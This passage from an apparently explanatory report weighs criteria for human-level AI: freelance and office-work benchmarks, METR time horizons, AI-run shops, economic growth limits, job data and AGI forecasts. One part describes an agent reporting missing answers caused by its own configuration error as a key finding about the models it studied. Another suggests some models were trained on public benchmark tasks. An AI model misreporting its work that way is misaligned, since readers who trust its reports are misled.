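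No single person would come close to that across the whole index. One project requires a ring with a new stone, another an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, and another an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. A jeweller who can do the first will usually fail the other two, and a typical adult would fail nearly all 240. Mazeika and colleagues accept this because they designed the index to represent the whole remote economy, with all its specialists.

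Whether this result counts as human-level depends on what "human-level" means. Fable 5.2 is far better than a typical adult at these projects. But it falls short if the standard is all paid work, because it fails more than half of the projects, and the sample already leaves out physical work and anything that involves talking to a client.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

On the Remote Labor Index, the success rates of the models tested in July stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased.

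The time a project takes a person is a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI system when the kinds of work are so different. Many projects take a long time because they involve a lot of fiddly detail, such as a 3D model of earbuds with five short animations that took a freelancer 60 hours. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but the Center for AI Safety found that they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do fairly quickly.

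Anthropic found the opposite pattern in its records of how people use Claude, which succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Both findings can be true. Suppose a model succeeds at 10% of one-hour transcriptions and 5% of three-hour ones, and at 50% of ten-hour illustrations and 40% of twenty-hour ones. The model does worse on longer tasks within each kind of work, but a study that combined the two kinds would find that it did much better on the long tasks.

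METR uses the pattern within one kind of work to measure progress. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI system attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that can be written as

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the length of task at which the system succeeds half of the time.

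Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee, and the horizon is much shorter at a higher standard. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, METR first estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models can do much longer tasks. The drop is so large because these two figures imply that *b* is about 0.58, which means that halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. Going from 50% to 80% success means raising the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which takes more than three halvings.

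If the same curve held at 99% success, the horizon would be about seven seconds. That is surely too short, since the model could reliably do many things that take a person longer. The curve summarises the middle of the range reasonably well but is inaccurate at very high reliability, which payroll departments and pharmacies need.

### Office tasks

The work in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, is much more ordinary than the work in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quotation for a client. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or call it a tie.

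By February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had won 60% of these comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so on the whole the experts preferred its work to the professionals'.

This was a real achievement, but the tasks are tidy. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent gets one set of instructions and exactly the files it needs, and never has to ask a question or respond to criticism. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier over time. One asks for a forecast-like analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model can now look up what happened.

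Newer results suggest another problem. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to build tests for AI, wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, kept them private, and compared models' scores on them with their scores on the public tasks.

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
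| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |

The new tasks may be harder, which would lower every score, but that doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 goes from last place to first. One would expect that change in ranking if developers had trained some models on the public tasks, or on very similar ones. The score of about 60% on unfamiliar office tasks is a better estimate than 86%, and it is still impressive.

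Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that GDPval has the same flaw as most benchmarks, because models beat its human baseline soon after its release but had little effect on the economy. This is some evidence of a flaw, but the effect may also be small because employers are slow to use what the models can do. The results on the new tasks are more direct evidence that the public scores are too high.

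Mercor has also built APEX-Agents, a set of shorter tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each takes about two hours, and the agent has to find what it needs in deliberately messy files, many of them about other clients. An AI marks the answers against a list of facts they should contain. The best score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on an updated version. So clutter alone no longer stops the best agents, at least when there is a definite answer to find.

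### The standard for an employee

Epoch AI tested models on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. It had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and no human help. Epoch's researchers marked the results by hand against a list of what they would require of a colleague.

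In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The unmet requirements were often the important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

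A careful employee might also set the limit too low, but she would probably wonder why a fifth of her data was missing, and fixing the mistake would take her an afternoon. The agent reported the result of its mistake as a conclusion, which would mislead a reader who trusted the report.

In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work* and got better results. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

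"None" is a slightly harsh summary. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch's researchers had already removed that task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work. If Epoch had kept the list of tasks fixed, it would have recorded one success in October.

Epoch's test has only 11 tasks, all from one research group with exacting standards, so its results are weak evidence of how many jobs AI could do elsewhere. They do show how much a model's score depends on the pass mark. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* sets 50 tax assignments in which an agent has to search a client's records and notice things the client may have missed. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the requirements, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. A high pass mark is reasonable for tax returns, because one that is 80% right can be worse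 than none, but it would be needlessly strict for the first draft of a press release.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at work its own researchers give them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That average covers success rates from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

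Somebody needed the results of these tasks, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. But the researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. If they learn which tasks agents do well and delegate only those, the success rate will rise without any improvement in the agents. If they delegate harder work as the agents improve, the rate will understate the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its current agents the tasks from March.

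### Running a shop

In all of these tests, someone sets the task and the agent stops when it has finished. A few agents have had the less clearly defined job of running a small business. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs moved the goods.

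The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed out the problem, it announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days.

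Anthropic and Andon Labs continued the project with newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager, and the business mostly stopped losing money. But a version in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* finished more than $1,000 in debt after journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

Most of these mistakes would not show up in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, because each task in those tests has one brief and no customers. Claudius could certainly calculate that selling a cube for less than it paid would lose money. It failed because, over weeks, it kept agreeing to customers' requests without retaining what it had already learned.

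The models used in these shops are much less capable than Fable 5.2, so their losses are weak evidence of how current systems would perform. A profit would not have been strong evidence of human-level AI either, since an ordinary vending machine makes one by selling at fixed prices.

### Why the scores disagree

Even the newest scores range from about 10% to above 80%. The measurements differ in almost every respect.

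| Measurement | Unit | Who marks it | What it leaves out | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project, averaging 29 hours | Trained people, against a professional's work | Clients, physical work, slow results | 41.3% of projects |
| GDPval | An office task, averaging 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | Questions, feedback, irrelevant files | 74% wins and ties in February |
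| APEX-Agents | A task in banking, consulting or law, averaging 2 hours | An AI, against a list of facts | The web, colleagues, clients | 75.5% |
| Epoch's reports | One of 11 staff tasks | Epoch's researchers, against a list of requirements | Feedback, all other employers | 82% of requirements, no task passed |

The floor plan project shows how one piece of work could produce most of these scores. Of the three models' attempts that the Center for AI Safety published in July, Fable 5's were the best, with a fairly accurate plan and a detailed 3D model, but they still would not have been acceptable as finished work. Fable 5 therefore gets no credit for this project on the Remote Labor Index, the same as if it had submitted nothing.

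Suppose an architect instead marked the same files against 20 requirements, such as correct room dimensions, readable labels and a door that opens without hitting the basin. Fable 5 might meet 15 of them and score 75%. If the pass mark were 95%, its score would again be zero. If the client had ordered the plan, the furniture layouts and the pictures as three separate tasks, Fable 5 might have passed one of the three.

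The choice of judge matters as much as the unit. Someone who compared only the pictures of the bathroom might have preferred GPT-5.5's, and would have learned it was a fake only by opening the 3D model. A hurried expert or an AI judge could pick the weakest of the three systems as the winner on that project.

Which projects a test includes depends on what its designers want to know. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) deliberately leave out fields such as property and government, and concentrate on those where they expect the most capable AI to be worth the most, such as chip design and biology. The best model on their test scored 12% in early November. The low score is useful for tracking the best models, which requires a test with room for improvement, but it is a poor estimate of how much paid work AI can do because the tasks were not chosen to represent paid work.

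These scores leave out the work that came before the brief. Somebody visited the site, photographed it, and found out what the client disliked about the old bathroom and could afford to change. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

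Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with perfect scores on tests like these would mostly change how professionals work rather than replace them, with professionals spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. The value of a nearly finished floor plan would then depend on how long it takes to find the errors. If one wall is 20 centimetres too short and nothing marks which one, the designer has to measure every wall again.

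## Economic change as a sign of human-level AI

Tests on floor plans and tax returns show what a system can do with work that someone gives it. A much broader standard is the effect of AI on the whole economy. Some argue that if machines could do most of what people do, output would grow far faster than it ever has.

In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that the real benchmark for AGI was the world economy growing at 10% a year, and dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The world economy has grown at roughly 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years, whereas growth of 10% would double it in just over seven.

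Transformative AI is a similar standard with no numerical threshold. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. A repeat of it would therefore be transformative but fall far short of Nadella's benchmark.

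Growth figures are weaker evidence about a particular AI agent than a manager's three-month trial of it, because they combine the effects of every AI system with those of oil prices, wars and interest rates. A thousand narrow programs, each good at one task, could together produce fast growth even if none came close to human level. Growth also depends on use, so a system able to do every job in the country would not affect the figures if nobody had put it to work yet.

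### Why growth can lag behind ability

When American factory owners first bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David argued that the big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI. Most had not really begun to use it on a large scale, he said, and others had become temporarily less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use it but were not yet producing more.

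Counting the firms that pay for AI can easily overstate adoption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found 56.1% of businesses paying for AI in August 2026. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

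Delay has causes other than reorganisation. Licensing rules and customer preferences can keep a capable system out of a job, and the system may cost more to run than the person it would replace. Even a system that deserves trust can take years to earn it. For example, a bank that lets an AI approve mortgages has to wait to see how many borrowers default.

Some work may stay with people because an institution needs someone to hold accountable, as OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out. Lower costs can also raise demand so much that an industry needs more workers. For example, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that hospitals want more radiologists than before because AI lets each of them read many more scans.

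### A limit on the speed-up

Even when firms adopt AI quickly, the work it doesn't do limits the gain. Suppose a designer spends ten hours on each project, and AI can now do half the work instantly. Each project then takes five hours, so the designer can finish twice as many, but improving the AI's half further can't raise that number.

More generally, let the whole project take one unit of time, and let AI make a share *s* of it *k* times faster. The project now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

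speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If the AI's share takes no time, *s*/*k* falls to zero and the speed-up reaches its limit of 1/(1 − *s*). Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. The last column below applies it to a whole economy and spreads the gain over 20 years.

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Limit on the speed-up | Growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% |
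| 80% | 5 | 8.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 12.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 25.9% |

To sustain Nadella's 10% for 20 years by automation alone, AI would have to take over about 85% of all work, including physical work.

The formula assumes that *s* is a share of working time, not of the number of tasks. It also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the designer would have drafted while waiting for a building permit, instant drafting saves no time. The remaining work must also take as long as before, but checking the AI's drawings would lengthen it, and a good simulation might let the designer skip a slow step. For a whole economy, the formula assumes that people whose work AI takes over can do the work that remains, but a translator who loses their job can't immediately become a nurse.

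People also have to keep spending a similar share of their money on the things that become cheaper. If drawings become a hundred times cheaper and people buy only three times as many, drawings shrink to a tiny part of the economy, and further price cuts hardly matter. Nolan reports that the economist Ben Moll lists five conditions for explosive growth. One is that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and another is that automation spreads far faster than it ever has.

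The limit helps in judging the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which AI does almost all knowledge work by itself and the American economy grows by 15% a year. If knowledge work took up half of all working time, doing it instantly would double output once, which is only about five years of growth at that rate. Growth could continue only if AI also sped up the other half, for instance by designing better robots. Anthropic doesn't claim to know which scenario is most likely. The economists Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade.

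### Is human-level AI a milestone?

Narayanan and Kapoor take the lag as a reason not to treat AGI as a milestone. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They argue that AI affects the economy only as it spreads, and that electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread. No level of ability will therefore cause a sudden change, and a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. People will be able to tell only in retrospect whether a system was transformative.

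They apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that this definition describes the state of the world rather than a system, since an AI, however capable it is, can't do a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people.

The example shows that the use of a system depends on permission, but not that its ability does, since testers could try the system in a simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could convincingly simulate the messiness of most real work. That is a good reason to test systems in real workplaces, but testers could do so before AI is widely used.

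The comparison with electricity is also less convincing for a human-level system, because an electric motor couldn't reorganise the factory that used it. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of bottlenecks includes developing products, training staff and reorganising firms. People do all of these things, so a human-level system could do them too. It would therefore keep raising *s* in the formula, and an increase from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 to 100.

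Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. They argue that developers have to do largely separate work to make AI useful in each field. This fairly described the systems of 2025. But a system that needs so much adaptation is below human level at learning new work, so its slow spread can't show how fast a human-level system would spread.

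A general worker would still not remove every bottleneck. It could draft a safety law in a minute, but a parliament would have to pass it, and it could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. In ordinary office work, human-level AI would probably spread much faster than electricity did, but not much faster where progress depends on permission or the passage of time.

### Growth from building data centres

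So far, AI has affected the American economy mainly through investment. Investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025, but Furman calculated that it accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth in other parts of the economy.

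In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the economy with one that had no boom, and estimated a much smaller effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. A chip from Taiwan counts as investment, but statisticians then subtract it as an import, so buying it adds nothing to American GDP. Furman estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom.

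None of these figures is direct evidence of what AI can do. A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not its computers ever do useful work. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the buildout will average 3.63% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than past booms in railways or telecommunications. This spending reflects what investors expect from AI, and investors have been wrong about both railways and telecommunications.

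Productivity, or output per hour of work, is more relevant. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise it, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, and that he expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to 10%. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

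GDP can also miss real benefits. Parents who replace a $50 tutoring session with a free chatbot reduce measured spending by $50, even if their child learns just as much.

### Jobs for young people

National totals can hide changes in particular occupations. Anthropic compared what language models could do in about 800 occupations with what people were using Claude for. To estimate what models could do, it used earlier ratings of whether a model, alone or with extra software, could at least double the speed of each task. By those ratings, models could help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while Claude's use covered 33%.

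The gap is some evidence that use lags behind ability, but it exaggerates the lag. Helping a person do a task twice as fast is much easier than doing the task unaided. The 33% figure also excludes people who use rival models, and counts tasks that people do together with Claude at only half weight.

Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and its analysis could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. But people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. This fall was barely statistically significant, and older workers had no such fall. Anthropic also cites Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment in exposed occupations fell by 6% to 16% for the same age group, mainly because employers were hiring less.

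A system that could replace any worker would threaten a 45-year-old accountant's job as much as a new graduate's. A fall in hiring mainly among beginners fits better with AI that does the simple tasks firms used to give them. But it also fits with more capable AI if employers are slow to respond, because they find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Anthropic also notes that some of the people who weren't hired may have kept their old jobs or gone back to education.

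Surveys of workers also suggest mild effects. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed American adults in which about 3% had lost a job to AI, 6% had moved into roles that AI created and 9% had received promotions linked to AI. The 3% is probably too low, because a poll of employed people leaves out anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another.

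### The market for freelancers

Freelance work should respond to AI sooner than ordinary employment, because clients who no longer need freelancers can stop posting jobs. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became a better one.

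The number of advertised projects has fallen more steeply. The data company Vollna counted 32% fewer writing projects and 20% fewer translation projects on Upwork in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. AI isn't the only possible cause. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork was also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google search.

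Some of the remaining work is getting bigger. OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study, *Work at the Frontier*, on 10 November 2026. Fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52% larger than other projects in the same line of work and month, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours. These correlations suggest larger projects rather than better pay.

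Falling demand for freelancers is good evidence that AI is useful but weak evidence that it is human-level. Clients can settle for a system that is worse than a professional if it is good enough for the price. In February 2026, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects came mostly from Upwork freelancers, was 4.2%. Yet Upwork acknowledged in the first quarter of that year that AI was cutting into contracts worth $500 or less.

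### Steam engines and banned machines

Steam power transformed economies, although a steam engine has no intelligence, so economic transformation alone isn't sufficient evidence of human-level ability. Counting only transformations caused by AI doesn't remove the problem, because a narrow AI could have similar effects. A program that could only design cheap batteries might transform transport and electricity supply without being able to write a letter.

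Fast growth in a single country is an even weaker sign. China grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had, and Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil. Nadella's benchmark excludes these cases because it applies to the whole world. If the world economy grew by 10% a year for a decade, very capable AI would be a likely cause, though that AI might be many specialised systems rather than one with human-level ability.

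The criterion can also fail a system that has human-level ability. Suppose a system can do everything a solicitor does, but costs $900 an hour to run when a solicitor costs $300. Hardly anyone would use it. If computing then became 90% cheaper, firms would rush to adopt it at $90 an hour, and output would rise even though the system's ability had not changed. Similarly, if one country banned the system and its neighbour allowed it, only the neighbour's economy would benefit, although the system was equally capable in both.

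Slow growth is stronger evidence against human-level AI the longer people have been free to use the system. If human-level AI had a 5% chance of causing unmistakable growth within a year of its release, and such growth had a 1% chance of happening without it, a year without that growth would reduce the odds that the system is human-level by only about 4%. If the chances over 20 years were 80% and 10%, two decades without such growth would reduce the odds by almost four-fifths. The modest growth of 2026 is therefore almost no evidence either way about systems released that year.

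## How the choice of criterion changes forecasts

Two people can agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different dates for human-level AI, because one's criterion is the world economy growing by 10% a year and the other's is a convincing conversation. A forecast needs to specify an event clearly enough that someone can tell afterwards whether it happened.

Forecasting questions don't always get a clear answer. Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, had a question titled *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). The contest had last run in 2019, and Metaculus closed the question in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 of 111 questions about AI had a clear answer by June 2023, though some of the others may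 not have been due yet.

### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the answers to two similar questions. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

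The gap of 69 years is strange because occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, or come close. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility and to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

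Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out two other differences. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The second difference probably matters more. The first would add decades only if respondents thought major disruption very likely, whereas anyone who has just pictured a surgeon at work has a concrete obstacle in mind. Some may also have thought, reasonably, that a job involves more than its separate tasks.

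Forecasts differed even for the same event, depending on how the question was asked. Some respondents estimated the probability that machines would be able to do every task within a given number of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach a given level, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

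In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts therefore advises against quoting one median year. It combines the answers to the two questions and gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the uncertainty better than a single year, but it averages answers that differ for reasons nobody has explained.

The people surveyed in 2023 had not seen any of the models that now do freelance projects or prove theorems. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey about a narrower event. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times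 as much as human labour. So that the question could be settled, the institute asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that such a system existed.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting, gave 2047 instead of 2050. Because the experts' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, their overall chance of AGI is 40% by 2050, not 50%, and 60% by 2065. This suggests that the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

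The date also depends on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey from around the end of 2024 in which half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" (AI Impacts' term for machines that can do every task) by 2030. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Their median forecasts of 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, but this only weakly supports their forecast for 2030, which depends on every other kind of work as well.

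### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, each with four conditions that a single system must meet. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a system to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner silver prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, from images of the pages
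- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, in less than 100 hours of play

The stronger one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The rules, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces for a betting market, require a system to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions
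- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, when someone gives it suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt

The table gives the median dates in Metaculus listings from October 2025 and June 2026, and in Metaculus' listing from about October 2026.

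| Question | October 2025 | June 2026 | About October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | October 2027 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
| Stronger | June 2033 | February 2033 | November 2030 |

A still later estimate for the stronger question was 15 April 2030. The question's conditions had not changed, so the forecasters must have changed their minds about how soon a system would meet them. They have been too optimistic before. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for the weaker question, but the question was still unresolved when that month ended.

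By one count, the weaker question is nearly settled. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Ethan Mollick cited a post in March that credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game condition unmet. Combining results from three models is a minor problem, since newer models can do what all three did. The Turing test result is a more serious problem. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent, and GPT-4.5's opponents mostly made small talk.

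The Atari game requirement may be unmet only because nobody has taken an interest in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, given unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A system that can do this could probably learn a game from 1984, so a forecast on this question is partly a forecast of when someone will choose to demonstrate it.

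### GPT-6 Astra and the stronger question

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test case for the stronger question's conditions because whether it meets them depends heavily on how one interprets them.

For the Turing test, the rules require a system that can pass "reliably" but accept a single demonstration. They set no pass mark, and Metaculus's administrators decide whether the test was well designed. Jones and Bergen would be satisfied if judges did no better than chance, but an administrator might want a larger panel or judges who know how language models fail. The AGI Society's comparison of Astra with proposed tests lists only "prior GPT evidence" for Turing's game. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes, which is too short to meet this condition on any reading, although Astra might pass if someone ran the test.

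The two written tests look well within Astra's ability. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is far harder than a multiple-choice exam. But Astra could still fail the requirement of 75% in every MMLU subject. Researchers who checked the questions in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined. Even a system that knew virology perfectly could therefore lose marks where the answer key is wrong, unless it had memorised the key.

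Astra has no hands, but the rules provide for them. Suppose a laboratory connects it to two robot arms. Astra reads the manual and chooses each part, a separate program trained for gripping moves the fingers, and together they finish the car. The rules exclude specialised sub-systems "cobbled together", so a strict reader would say that Astra didn't build the car by itself. But the rules' example of a unified system is one that can report its progress and identify objects during the assembly. Astra could do that while the other program did the gripping, so a lenient reader could count the car as Astra's work. There is some support for the lenient reading, since people can't explain how they control their fingers either. The choice of reading could move the forecast by years, because a language model that directs a separate gripping program is much easier to build than one that controls every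 motor itself.

Any of three things can settle the question: a demonstration of all four abilities, a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he chooses, or a "confident credible statement" from the developer that an existing system could meet the conditions. The question may therefore be settled without anyone building the car, and OpenAI could settle it with a press release if people believed it. The OpenAI president's remark that AGI was here isn't enough, because he didn't refer to these conditions. The question was still open in November.

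### The bet for 2029

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000.

Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges in each trial interview one computer and three people by text message. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The judges then say whether each candidate is human and rank all four from least to most human. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

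Because of the ranking, even a perfect imitation of a person could easily fail the test. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would come in the top two about half of the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer must pass, so a committee with one member for each side and a neutral third will have to decide. If the computer has a 60% chance of passing each trial, it has a 94% chance of passing at least one of three and a 22% chance of passing all three.

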